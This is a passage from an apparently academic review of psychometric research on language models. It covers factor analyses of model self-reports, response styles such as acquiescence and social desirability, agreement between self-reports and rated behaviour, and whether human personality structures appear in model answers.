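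A ratio can also be high only because the denominator is tiny. Suppose that in the human-simulation framing 47 models answer 4 and three answer 5, which gives a variance of 0.056. If the variance in the neutral framing is 1, the ratio is about 18. If one more model switches from 4 to 5, the ratio falls to about 14.

Plisiecki and colleagues then gave each model a weighted average of its neutral answers, in which questions with higher ratios counted for more. This average correlates with the first component at 0.864. Because both scores use the same neutral answers, they would correlate to some extent whatever the component measures. If some models give higher numbers than others, many broad averages of their answers will correlate with the first component. The revised paper therefore describes this as an in-sample convergence check.

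The first version also tried to rule out a general tendency to agree by showing that high-scoring models stand out more on questions with high ratios than on questions with low ones. But a general tendency to agree could also produce this pattern. Models differ little in the neutral framing on most questions with low ratios, so any systematic difference between models, whatever its source, will be harder to see there.

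#### Ratings by people

The most informative test uses human judgements of the questions. Three Polish psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis and saw none of the models' answers, rated 300 questions on six qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Plisiecki and colleagues could match 289 of these questions to a correlation with the component. They first related each rating to these correlations separately and then entered all six into one regression:

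| Rating of the question | Correlation on its own | Weight in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.225 | 0.233 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | −0.093 |
| Beliefs about other people or the world | −0.052 | 0.036 |
| Dependence on a human body or society | −0.031 | −0.011 |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | 0.033 |
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 |

Only inner-life content and social desirability have weights that differ reliably from zero. The inner-life weight is 0.233, which means that if two questions match on everything else except that one has an inner-life rating one standard deviation higher, that question's predicted correlation with the component is about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. So models that score high on the component tend to agree more with statements about inner life, even among equally flattering statements.

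Social desirability has a larger weight than inner-life content. High-scoring models tend to accept unflattering statements about themselves, which low-scoring models tend to reject. The 95% intervals are wide (0.05 to 0.41 for inner-life content and −0.65 to −0.16 for social desirability), so it isn't certain which matters more. Together the six ratings explain 22.1% of the variance. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

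These results only partly support the Pinocchio reading. A model that rejects "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" may be declining to claim feelings or avoiding an unflattering answer, and the ratings can't show which. A person who denies ever feeling overwhelmed is probably giving a socially desirable answer, but the same denial from a language model may also be accurate, since it may have no emotions to lose control of.

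### The Gavagai scale

One questionnaire in the battery, the Gavagai scale, has eight statements about a person's "gavagai", a meaningless word. The researcher Andrew Maul took statements about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai".

People's answers to such statements still pass the usual checks. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes research in which the answers were internally consistent, had a clear factor structure and correlated with other variables. Maul also tried placeholder Latin and items that had only a number and no statement. One explanation is that people supply their own meaning. Another is that the sentences keep their original grammar, so people can still express a belief that people's qualities are fixed or changeable.

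Language models also gave patterned answers to the scale. Of the 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues questioned, 45 answered all eight statements, and parallel analysis indicated two factors. A clear factor within a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that models have the trait the questionnaire is named after.

The paper does not state how strongly the Gavagai scores correlate with the first component, and it refers readers to its data repository for the correlations of individual questionnaires. A high correlation would suggest that the component includes something unrelated to content, such as a preference for high numbers. A low one would be evidence against such a preference, but it would provide little evidence about social desirability, because having a changeable gavagai is not socially desirable.

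### Missing answers, intervals and the order of the models

A model that leaves out one question gets no score for that questionnaire. About 8.1% of answers were unusable. If these gaps were scattered at random, only about four of the 50 models (8%) would complete a questionnaire with 30 questions. The gaps are more concentrated than that, but only two models completed COPE, a questionnaire about coping with problems.

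COPE should not count as evidence that the component extends to coping, because two complete profiles are too few to estimate a factor. The two models necessarily get equal and opposite scores, and if the other 48 get zeros, the standardised column consists of 5, −5 and 48 zeros. Its correlation with any other column is then a tenth of the difference between those two models' standardised scores in that column, whatever the other 48 scored. However, one column out of 45 can't create a component that explains 47.1% of the variance, and leaving it out would probably raise the share to about 48%.

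In the rest of the table, setting missing scores to zero mostly weakens the correlations. Suppose two questionnaires correlate at 0.5, and each lacks scores for a separately chosen random fifth of the models. Filling the gaps with zeros lowers the expected correlation to 0.4. If the same models are missing from both, the correlation stays at 0.5 but describes only the models that answered. Zeros also give models that refuse questions about feelings a middling score, although their refusals suggest a low one.

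Plisiecki and colleagues give a 95% interval for each model's position. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using 45 questionnaires drawn at random from the original 45, with repeats allowed. The intervals show how much a model's position depends on the choice of questionnaires. Every repetition reuses the same answers, so the intervals leave out the randomness in how a model answers. Measuring that randomness would require a second round of answers.

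Changing the framing alters the order of the models considerably. The first component still explains 41.3% of the variance with the functional-analogue framing, but the rank correlation between the models' weighted averages in the two framings was only 0.48. A model's place on this general component thus depends a good deal on whether the prompt includes a reminder that it is a language model. The loadings change as well. In the first version of the paper, their average congruence coefficient between the two framings, computed within each questionnaire, was 0.70, far below the conventional threshold of 0.95. Between the neutral and human-simulation framings it was 0.59.

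### A retest with two dimensions

The only published retest appears to come from largely the same team. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) went back to the answers to individual questions and found two components above the level of noise. After a varimax rotation, one grouped statements about distress, loss of control and questionable ambitions, such as wanting power. The other grouped statements about warmth, joy, absorption, inner dialogue and meaning, such as "even little things can make me happy".

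The researchers built a new questionnaire around this division, with 24 questions for each dimension. Scale A measures how far a model attributes to itself experiences that developers may consider unsafe for an assistant to claim. Scale B measures how far it describes a pleasant and socially acceptable inner life. They wrote three versions of every question: the original wording, a paraphrase and a new question on the same theme.

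The team gave all three versions to the 41 original models that were still available. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between versions, whereas scores on different scales correlated at 0.27. The two dimensions therefore do not depend on particular sentences, but the variance ratio does. When the team re-estimated the ratio for each question, the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.54 for identical wording, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new questions.

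With the original wording, the models' scores correlated at 0.93 with those from the first study. This suggests that random variation in the answers does not explain the large gaps between models. The researchers say the two rounds were eight months apart, which is hard to reconcile with the original list of models because it includes Mistral Small 2603. That model's name dates it to March 2026, and the follow-up appeared in July.

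The retest also had models simulate a person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models with the lowest A scores agreed with statements of distress at 0.19 in the neutral framing and 0.47 in the human-simulation framing. For the quarter with the highest scores, agreement hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that low-scoring models can produce such answers but withhold them in the first person. The high-scoring models may also have been answering as an imagined person in both framings, since the neutral framing did not rule this out. Both explanations concern how a model presents itself and require no difference in emotional stability.

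Some of the best evidence for the inner-experience interpretation comes from rewording the questions. Questions on scale B kept their loadings only if the paraphrase still described an experience, so versions that began with "I process" lost them. A general tendency to agree with positive statements would not obviously produce that difference.

#### Response styles in the retest

Acquiescence remains a problem because only four of the 24 questions on each scale are reverse-worded, so a model that agrees with everything scores high on both. Plisiecki and colleagues report that raw scores correlate at about 0.6 with an index of acquiescence (about 36% shared variance), and that this was also true of the original questions. The website for the new questionnaire, *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, shows each model's acquiescence next to its scores, with advice to be cautious when the value is extreme.

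In a second sample, of 206 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), scales A and B correlated at 0.36. After the researchers removed the part predicted by acquiescence, the correlation fell to 0.03. This near-zero value is also evidence against social desirability, a single preference for flattering answers, driving both scales. Scale A consists largely of unflattering statements and scale B of flattering ones, so models with a stronger preference would score lower on A and higher on B, making the adjusted correlation clearly negative. However, the acquiescence index uses only four questions, so the adjustment probably leaves some acquiescence behind, which could hide a negative correlation.

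Response styles can also form two dimensions of their own. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) applies PCA to six indices of exaggeration, denial and inconsistency in models' reports about their own thinking. The indices are based on those in clinical questionnaires. Two components, one for over-reporting and one for under-reporting, explain 94.6% of the variance. This percentage is high partly because several of the indices nearly duplicate each other. The two main indices of over-reporting, for example, correlate at 0.987.

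#### The effect of post-training

The second sample allowed a more direct test of whether post-training is responsible. For 67 models, it included both the base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a post-trained version. Scores on scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on the scale from 0 to 1. Scores on scale A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. The most striking case was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose score fell from 0.47 to 0.08.

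Base models can't follow the usual chat format, so the researchers had to force them to choose a number on the scale, while the post-trained versions answered in the chat format. The average rise on scale B therefore includes any effect of this difference in format. A second result avoids this problem because it concerns only post-trained models. Larger ones tended to have lower A scores (correlation −0.42), while the correlation among base models was 0.11. The pattern also appeared in 11 of 14 series of post-trained models from the same generation, so release date is unlikely to explain it. However, the team had not predicted this result and regards it as provisional.

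The two dimensions are entangled in base models and separate only after post-training. The factors therefore describe assistants that developers have trained in broadly similar ways. A model's position on scale A or B may be stable, but the same questions could produce other factors in a sample of differently trained models.

A model that agrees with statements about overwhelming emotions on a questionnaire may still deny being sentient when asked directly. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked several open-weight models about their own consciousness and checked the answers with classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. The models denied being sentient, and the larger Qwen models did so more confidently. This is consistent with the effect of size on scale A, where small models tend to score higher,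 but the small models denied being sentient too.

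## Questionnaires written for language models

A model's answers to a human questionnaire may fail to match its behaviour because the model is bad at describing itself or because the questions don't suit it. A model that could describe its own habits quite well might still have nothing meaningful to report about nausea or its life's purpose. Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking about habits in which models clearly differ, such as refusing harmless requests. If the answers still don't match behaviour, human vocabulary that doesn't suit models can't be the reason.

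*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) warns that human trait categories may miss important differences between models. It recommends using factor analysis to derive the dimensions from models' own data, then testing them against external measures of safety. Lin similarly calls for "computational analogs", psychological concepts redefined to fit how models work.

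In *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) collected 349 adjectives that people might apply to voice assistants such as Alexa, partly from 30,000 online reviews, and had 744 people rate them. A factor analysis showed that the Big Five did not describe the assistants adequately. However, these ratings came from people, and a model's descriptions of itself could have yet another structure.

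### Building the questionnaire

Contreras wrote a questionnaire for models to answer about themselves. It covers 12 candidate dimensions on which earlier research found that models differ, including flattery, refusals, hedging, length, apologies and unrequested offers of help. For each dimension he wrote 20 direct statements (240 in total), such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", which models rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He also wrote five scenarios per dimension (60 in total), each with four possible responses.

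The statements describe observable habits and avoid words such as "feel" and "enjoy". They also avoid self-critical wording, because models uniformly deny doing anything "unnecessarily". One statement about excessive refusals therefore reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every question 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. Contreras used the first 15 runs to find the factors and the other 15 to check them. The first half has 375 rows, one for each run of each model. He gave each row a weight of 1/15 so that every model counts once and the analysis treats the sample as 25 cases instead of 375. The weights don't change the correlations, because every model has the same number of rows.

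The factor analysis covered the 240 direct questions. Contreras kept a question if it loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and below 0.30 on the others, which left 100 questions.

### The five factors

| Factor | What a high-scoring model claims | Questions | Alpha | Congruence between halves | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | It adapts to the user and engages | 29 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 8.0% |
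| Deference | It stays within the request and withholds judgement | 26 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 7.8% |
| Guardedness | It is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | 0.936 | 0.968 | 5.5% |
| Boldness | It is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 0.930 | 0.957 | 5.0% |
| Verbosity | It adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 19 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 4.9% |

Alpha, or Cronbach's alpha, is a common measure of reliability. It rises with the number of questions and with the correlations between them, and its maximum is 1.

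Together the five factors explain 31.2% of the variance. Chance alone might produce as much, since the five largest components of random averages for 25 models and 240 questions would explain about 30%. This comparison somewhat understates the factors, because the real table also contains variation between runs of the same model, which lowers the share they explain.

The alphas are better evidence that the factors are real, even though the selection of questions inflates them. Columns of random numbers picked by the same loading rule would correlate at roughly 0.3, and 29 of them would have an alpha above 0.9. But the alphas in the table correspond to average correlations of 0.45 to 0.59, clearly more than selection alone would produce.

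The high congruence between halves is less informative, because both halves contain the same models. When Contreras averaged each model's runs before the analysis, he found the same factors, with a congruence of at least 0.990. The factors therefore describe differences between models. When the cases are the 30 runs of a single model, most alphas are close to zero, so the factors mostly disappear.

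All five factors kept a congruence of at least 0.90 in 13 of the 17 repetitions that each left out one developer. Congruence fell to 0.611 for verbosity without OpenAI's models, to 0.806 for guardedness without Anthropic's three, and to 0.867 for boldness without just one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A factor that changes this much when one of 25 models is removed might look quite different in a new sample.

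Contreras also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes in advance which questions belong to which factor and measures how well these factors reproduce the correlations in the second half of the runs. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the factors do no better than assuming that all questions are uncorrelated. In his preregistration, a plan published before data collection, Contreras required a CFI above 0.90. The CFI was 0.528 when each question could load on one factor and 0.646 when questions could load on several. With just the four strongest questions per factor, it rose to 0.864 and 0.943 respectively. Five factors therefore summarise a small set of the strongest questions well, but the full set of 100 poorly. Contreras points out that low values are typical of broad personality questionnaires, and he relies on the congruence coefficients instead.

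### Five factors or nineteen?

The preregistered rule for choosing the number of factors was parallel analysis, which suggested 19. Contreras rejected this result because most of the 19 were small, had at most three questions with high loadings and were hard to interpret. He then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution, which had the highest congruence between halves and kept the most questions.

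The study compared only solutions with five or more factors, so it does not show whether two or three would have done nearly as well. The five factors are also not a compact summary, since they leave more than two thirds of the variance unexplained.

The 19 factors may also be an artefact. If the parallel analysis used random tables of 375 independent rows, its threshold was far too low, and most accidental differences between the 25 models would pass it. Random tables of 25 rows would give a much higher threshold, and fewer than five factors might remain.

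### Agreeing and disagreeing

About half of the original statements were reverse-worded to cancel acquiescence, but the selection of statements undid this balance. According to the published scoring key, a model gets a high responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements on that scale and a high deference score by disagreeing with all 26. On the other three scales, it gets a high score by agreeing with every statement.

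Some statements on the same scale nearly contradict each other. A model raises its responsiveness score by rejecting both "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated" and "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". It raises its boldness score by accepting both "I state things plainly without qualifying language" and "I add reminders that individual situations differ even when responding to straightforward factual questions". Response styles easily explain these pairs of answers, but a trait of responsiveness or boldness does not.

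If some models tend to agree more than others (acquiescence), they should score lower on responsiveness and deference and higher on the other three scales. The three largest correlations between the models' scores fit this prediction. Responsiveness correlates at −0.63 with boldness and at 0.43 with deference, and deference correlates at −0.64 with guardedness. But the other correlations are no larger than 0.28, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. If it were, boldness and verbosity, for example, should correlate more strongly, because agreeing raises the score on both.

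A low score on the deference scale may show only that a model readily chooses "strongly agree" for a description of good behaviour. All models score between 1.01 and 1.98, so they all agree with most of the 26 statements and differ mainly in whether they choose 4 or 5. Many of the statements are flattering, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question".

Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the alphas and advises particular caution with boldness and verbosity. Based on the scoring key, the same caution seems warranted for all five scales.

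He also gave the models a 44-question Big Five questionnaire. None of the 25 correlations between its traits and his factors was significant after correction for the number of tests. He takes this as a sign that the two questionnaires measure different things. With only 25 models, however, a correlation had to exceed about 0.59 to be significant after the correction. The largest, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53, so the factors may still overlap considerably with human traits.

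### Self-report compared with behaviour

Contreras tested the factors against behaviour with 20 messages like those ordinary users send, four for each factor. "When did the roman empire fall?" tests verbosity, because a short answer is enough. One message for guardedness requests a thriller scene in which the hero gets a fake driving licence. Each model answered every message five times, for a total of 2,500 responses.

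A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) acted as judges, each rating all the responses except those from its own developer's models. People and judges used the same five statements, one per factor. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, and the last column corrects the first for unreliable measurement.

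| Factor | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Human ratings have an average correlation of 0.51 with the judges' ratings but only 0.09 with self-report. People and judges evidently detect differences between models that don't show up in the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scores slightly below average on guardedness by self-report but almost two standard deviations above average in human ratings.

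#### Correcting for unreliability

Noisy ratings can hide a real relationship. To estimate the noise, Contreras repeatedly split each model's human ratings into random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. For verbosity, this gave a reliability of 0.31. The self-reports were far more consistent, with a reliability of 0.994. The correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that measures with these reliabilities could be expected to reach:

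corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings).

For verbosity, the divisor is √(0.994 × 0.31) ≈ 0.56, which raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. For guardedness, the reliabilities are 0.975 and 0.62, so the divisor is 0.78 and the correlation changes from −0.14 to −0.18. Human raters agreed more about guardedness than about any other factor, so noise in their ratings is a poor explanation for the lack of a relationship.

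The correction also magnifies errors. The 95% interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70 before correction, and dividing its upper end by 0.56 gives an impossible correlation of 1.25. The corrected value of 0.71 is therefore a very rough estimate.

The result for verbosity also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano rates itself 3.7 standard deviations below average, and human raters put it 1.8 below. The scores that Contreras lists for individual models give a correlation of 0.35, slightly below the reported 0.40, and this falls to 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4 Nano's extreme score may also help explain why the verbosity factor changes so much without OpenAI's models.

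Self-reports also correlate weakly with measures that need no raters. Self-reported verbosity correlates at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's responses, 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and 0.35 with offers of further help. A count of refusal phrases did not work as a measure of guardedness, because it correlated at −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness.

#### What 25 models can show

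Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to reliably confirm a true correlation of 0.40. With 25 models, the intervals for single factors are wide, such as −0.21 to 0.46 for responsiveness and −0.33 to 0.47 for boldness, so a moderate relationship is possible for either. The average over the five factors has a narrower interval, −0.07 to 0.18, which makes a moderate relationship across all five unlikely.

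A mismatch between the scales and the ratings may explain some of the gap. Raters judged deference by whether the model deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement, but the deference scale includes statements about headings, encouragement and the length of answers. Even a model that knew its own habits perfectly might score differently on the two. The study avoids human trait words, as intended, but its factor names can still poorly describe what the questions measure.

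#### Agreement with judge models

Responsiveness is the only factor on which self-reports clearly agree with the judge models. Self-reports correlate at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. The correlation with the judges remains after Contreras controls for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the responses. He suggests that judges and self-reports may reflect the same learned idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that this scale works.

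The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant (p = 0.042), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. The judges' averages also cover 100 responses per model, while the human averages cover between 7 and 19, so noise lowers the human correlation more. Correcting for this noise raises the human correlation only to 0.26, which leaves much of the difference unexplained.

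### The same dimensions in two formats

The scenarios test whether the results depend on question format. A model rates how well a statement describes it in a direct question, and chooses which of four responses it would give in a scenario. If both formats measure the same dimension, models that score high in one should also score high in the other. The average correlation across matched dimensions was −0.067, so a model's rank on the direct questions does not help predict its rank on the scenarios.

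The disagreement between the direct questions and the scenarios is a serious problem for the view that the scores describe stable properties of models, because the developer, the model and the intended dimension are the same in both formats. The scenarios are also self-reports, so the disagreement arises before any comparison with behaviour. Part of it could come from unreliable scores, since each dimension has only five scenarios. It could also come from the 12 dimensions themselves, which did not appear as separate factors in the factor analysis of the direct questions.

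### Dimensions from other sources

A questionnaire that is new to models can still describe them in human categories. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "uninspiring" and "charismatic". They then placed the models on six axes, including one from fool to hero and another from angel to demon. These axes come from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closest matches for the closed-source models included the android Data from *Star Trek*. The method can show which characters a model's self-description resembles, but it can't discover a dimension peculiar to models, because their answers weren't used to define the axes.

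Other researchers derive dimensions without asking models to rate themselves. Zhao and colleagues use records of agents' behaviour. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use text that models have written. They wanted a system of values suited to models, as an alternative to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory of human values.

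Ye and colleagues used language models for each step before the final analysis. One model broke the text into short statements that express a value, and another named the values behind them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had a third model score new responses on each remaining value. PCA of these scores produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The models being tested never agreed or disagreed with statements about themselves, so acquiescence on a rating scale can't have produced the factors.

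The analysis had 693 rows, but they came from only 33 models, each tested under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values. Much of the variation may therefore be within models and caused by the prompts. A factor such as rule-following could show which values a model expresses together when a prompt steers it towards one of them, even if models differ little in rule-following without such a prompt. The scoring model could also create correlations, for example if it tends to score cautious answers as more responsible.

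Ye and colleagues report that their factors predict models' safety better than Schwartz's values do. For this test they measured values in the models' responses to prompts from SALAD-Bench, the safety benchmark that also supplied the safety scores. A response that refuses a dangerous request may therefore count both as safe and as evidence of social responsibility. The result shows that the factors capture something relevant to safety in these responses, but it is weaker evidence that they would predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

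## Many answers from one model: does the human factor structure appear?

Ye and colleagues' table mixed differences between models with differences between prompts. Other studies have a single model answer the same questionnaire hundreds of times, with some randomness or under a different persona each time. Researchers then analyse the completed questionnaires as if each came from a different person. If the Big Five appeared in such data, that would be a reason to think a human questionnaire measures the same things in models as in people.

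The results conflict. Studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly failed to find the human structure, though some larger models came closer. In a 2026 study, one model's answers sorted the questions into the same five groups as human answers do, even when the model was given little more than the age, sex and similar details of the people it was simulating. This suggests that the structure can come from what a model has learned about personality questions.

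### One model as a population

A questionnaire is meant to describe individuals, but validating it requires a group whose answers differ, because correlations can't be calculated without variation. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each prompt sampling a member. Factor analysis of a single model's answers assumes the model is a population. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* states this assumption explicitly, noting that models learn from text by countless people. It also acknowledges that if a model is more like an individual, the analysis can't properly estimate any underlying traits.

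Without added variation, one model's repeated answers hardly resemble those of a human population. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a questionnaire without personas, the answers to most questions never changed between runs, even at a temperature of 1. Researchers therefore have to supply the variation, and how they do so limits what a factor analysis can find.

If a model answers each question in a separate conversation and the prompt never changes, the randomness in one answer is independent of the randomness in another. The expected correlation between any two questions is therefore zero, and there is no factor to find. This explains why most alphas in Contreras's study were close to zero when the cases were 30 runs of one model. These low alphas are not evidence against stable traits, because a perfectly stable model would give identical answers in every run, and answers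 that don't vary can't correlate.

If the persona changes from one questionnaire to the next but each question still gets its own conversation, all the covariance comes from the personas:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the answers to two questions, and m₁ and m₂ are the model's average answers to them under each persona. A factor in such data describes how the persona texts move the answers. When the questions share a conversation, earlier answers can also influence later ones.

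Neither design shows how models differ from one another. In this invented example, two models answer under two personas:

| | Sociability | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, adventurous persona | 5 | 3 |
| Model A, timid persona | 3 | 5 |
| Model B, adventurous persona | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, timid persona | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that within each of two models, caution falls as sociability rises, but Model A averages 4 on both traits and Model B averages 2 on both. Between the models, the two traits then rise together. A study of one model therefore cannot confirm or contradict a component that separates models, such as the one Plisiecki and colleagues found.

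### Measurement invariance

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires the questionnaire to work in the same way for both, a property called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues define it as follows: respondents with the same level of a trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. The usual linear version is the one-factor model introduced earlier, with a constant added for each question:

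xⱼ = τⱼ + lⱼf + eⱼ,

where f is the trait and τⱼ is the answer expected when f is 0.

Researchers test invariance in steps, each adding a requirement. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts (τ), and strict invariance adds equal error variances. Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. If a model and a person are equally extraverted but the model tends to answer every question one point higher, its τ values are one point higher and it will look more extraverted.

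The same holds for comparisons between models, which may also use the answer scale differently. Sühr and colleagues suggest testing invariance between families such as Llama and GPT. They could not run such a test themselves because the factor model must first fit each group's data, and it did not fit the data from any of their models.

### Variation from randomness

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs* used no personas. It collected 401 responses each from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, drawing the temperature for each response at random between 0 and 1. It compared the valid responses (399, 387 and 401 respectively) with those of 365 people in Britain. The models and the people answered the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits with ten questions each, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, whose 42 questions cover traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. The models received all the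 questions in one prompt.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions in every response, so correlations with those questions could not be calculated and the researchers left this model out. They then tested whether the six expected factors fitted the HEXACO answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the calculation gave impossible correlations of more than 1 between factors. For GPT-4, it did not converge. It worked for the human data, but the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.75.

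An exploratory analysis, which does not fix the factors in advance, recovered most of the expected groups in the human data. But in both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions. Responses apparently varied in how much the model agreed with these statements, regardless of the trait. Many of the statements are unflattering ("People sometimes tell me that I'm too stubborn"), so the factor could reflect either the direction of the wording or social desirability.

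Mixing temperatures could also have distorted the factors. If a model's most common answer to several questions is 5, the average answer to each falls as the temperature rises, and the answers correlate for that reason alone. To check this, the researchers collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They found no sensible factor structure in these responses either.

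On the dark-traits scale, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little common variance to justify factor analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo also tended to score higher on honesty and humility when it scored higher on any of the four dark traits (correlations of 0.40 to 0.41), whereas in people these correlations were negative (−0.57 to −0.33). Average scores would have hidden these problems and could have suggested a dangerous model, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and angry entitlement.

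The researchers conclude that these human traits may not exist in language models. Their data can't show whether this is true, because there is no reason to expect random variation around a model's usual answers to follow the pattern of differences between people. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every question about sadistic cruelty in all 401 responses. We would expect the same answers from a model with a very stable disposition and from a model with no disposition but a fixed habit of denial.

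### Variation from personas

Giving a model personas makes its answers vary for a reason related to personality. Sühr and colleagues used 100 short self-descriptions, including one of a vegan who does yoga every day and works in marketing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the BFI-2 (12 questions per trait) once per persona in each of two settings. In the first, every question had its own conversation, and in the second, all 60 shared one. In a third setting, without personas, the researchers fixed the answer to the first question and let the model continue from there. Each setting produced 100 completed questionnaires per model.

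They ran PCA with a varimax rotation and kept five components. In human data, the questions on each trait load on one component, and reverse-worded questions load with the opposite sign. No model showed this pattern in any setting. Only GPT-4 gave reverse-worded questions the opposite sign, and only to a limited extent. With the first answer fixed, Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five. Noise in the loadings from a sample of 100 would blur five clear groups of questions but not remove them.

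The personas may partly explain the missing structure. It is hard to tell from a description of someone's diet and job how anxious that person is. If the personas hardly differ on a trait, the answers to questions about it won't vary together, and its factor can't appear however well the model plays them. The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, which makes separate traits harder to see in the answers.

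*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona. One set had 150 generic descriptions of four or five sentences each. The other described 1,000 real participants in a BBC survey by age, sex, education, occupation, income and similar facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the 44-question Big Five Inventory (BFI) and eight scales of related traits. Each question had its own conversation and the temperature was 0, so practically all the variation came from the personas.

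With generic personas, GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 scales and GPT-3.5 on 11. With demographic personas, GPT-4 reached it on only four and GPT-3.5 on three. GPT-4's answers with generic personas also came closest to the human factor structure. Most questions had loadings similar to those in human data, but all but one of the loadings on the neuroticism factor were below 0.40. With demographic personas, the analysis of GPT-4's answers failed because a covariance matrix had a negative eigenvalue, which would imply a negative variance. Petrov and colleagues think the estimated factors were too strongly correlated.

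Demographic facts predict personality only weakly in people, so even an ideal simulator would predict it poorly from them. Petrov and colleagues compared each simulated person with the real one, and the models missed trait scores by about 0.62 points on average. If a trait has a standard deviation of 0.7 among people, giving everybody the average score would miss by about 0.56 points. The errors were larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic. This fits the skewed answers both models gave under demographic personas, which made most simulated people look good.

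### Reliable scores with the wrong structure

Sühr and colleagues found alphas that would normally indicate good reliability, but the factor models did not fit. The table shows their results for personas when all the questions were asked in one conversation. They treat a CFI of 0.95 as acceptable.

| | Average alpha | Average CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
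| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit. GPT-4 fits about as well as people do when the analysis takes one trait at a time, and falls behind when all five have to fit together. (The human figure for all five traits comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, so that comparison is rough.)

These results can occur together because alpha depends only on the number of questions and their average correlation. Suppose the 12 questions of an extraversion scale fall into two groups of six, and questions correlate at 0.8 within a group and 0.1 across groups. The average correlation is 0.42, which gives an alpha of 0.90, yet the two groups are nearly unrelated, with totals that correlate at only 0.12.

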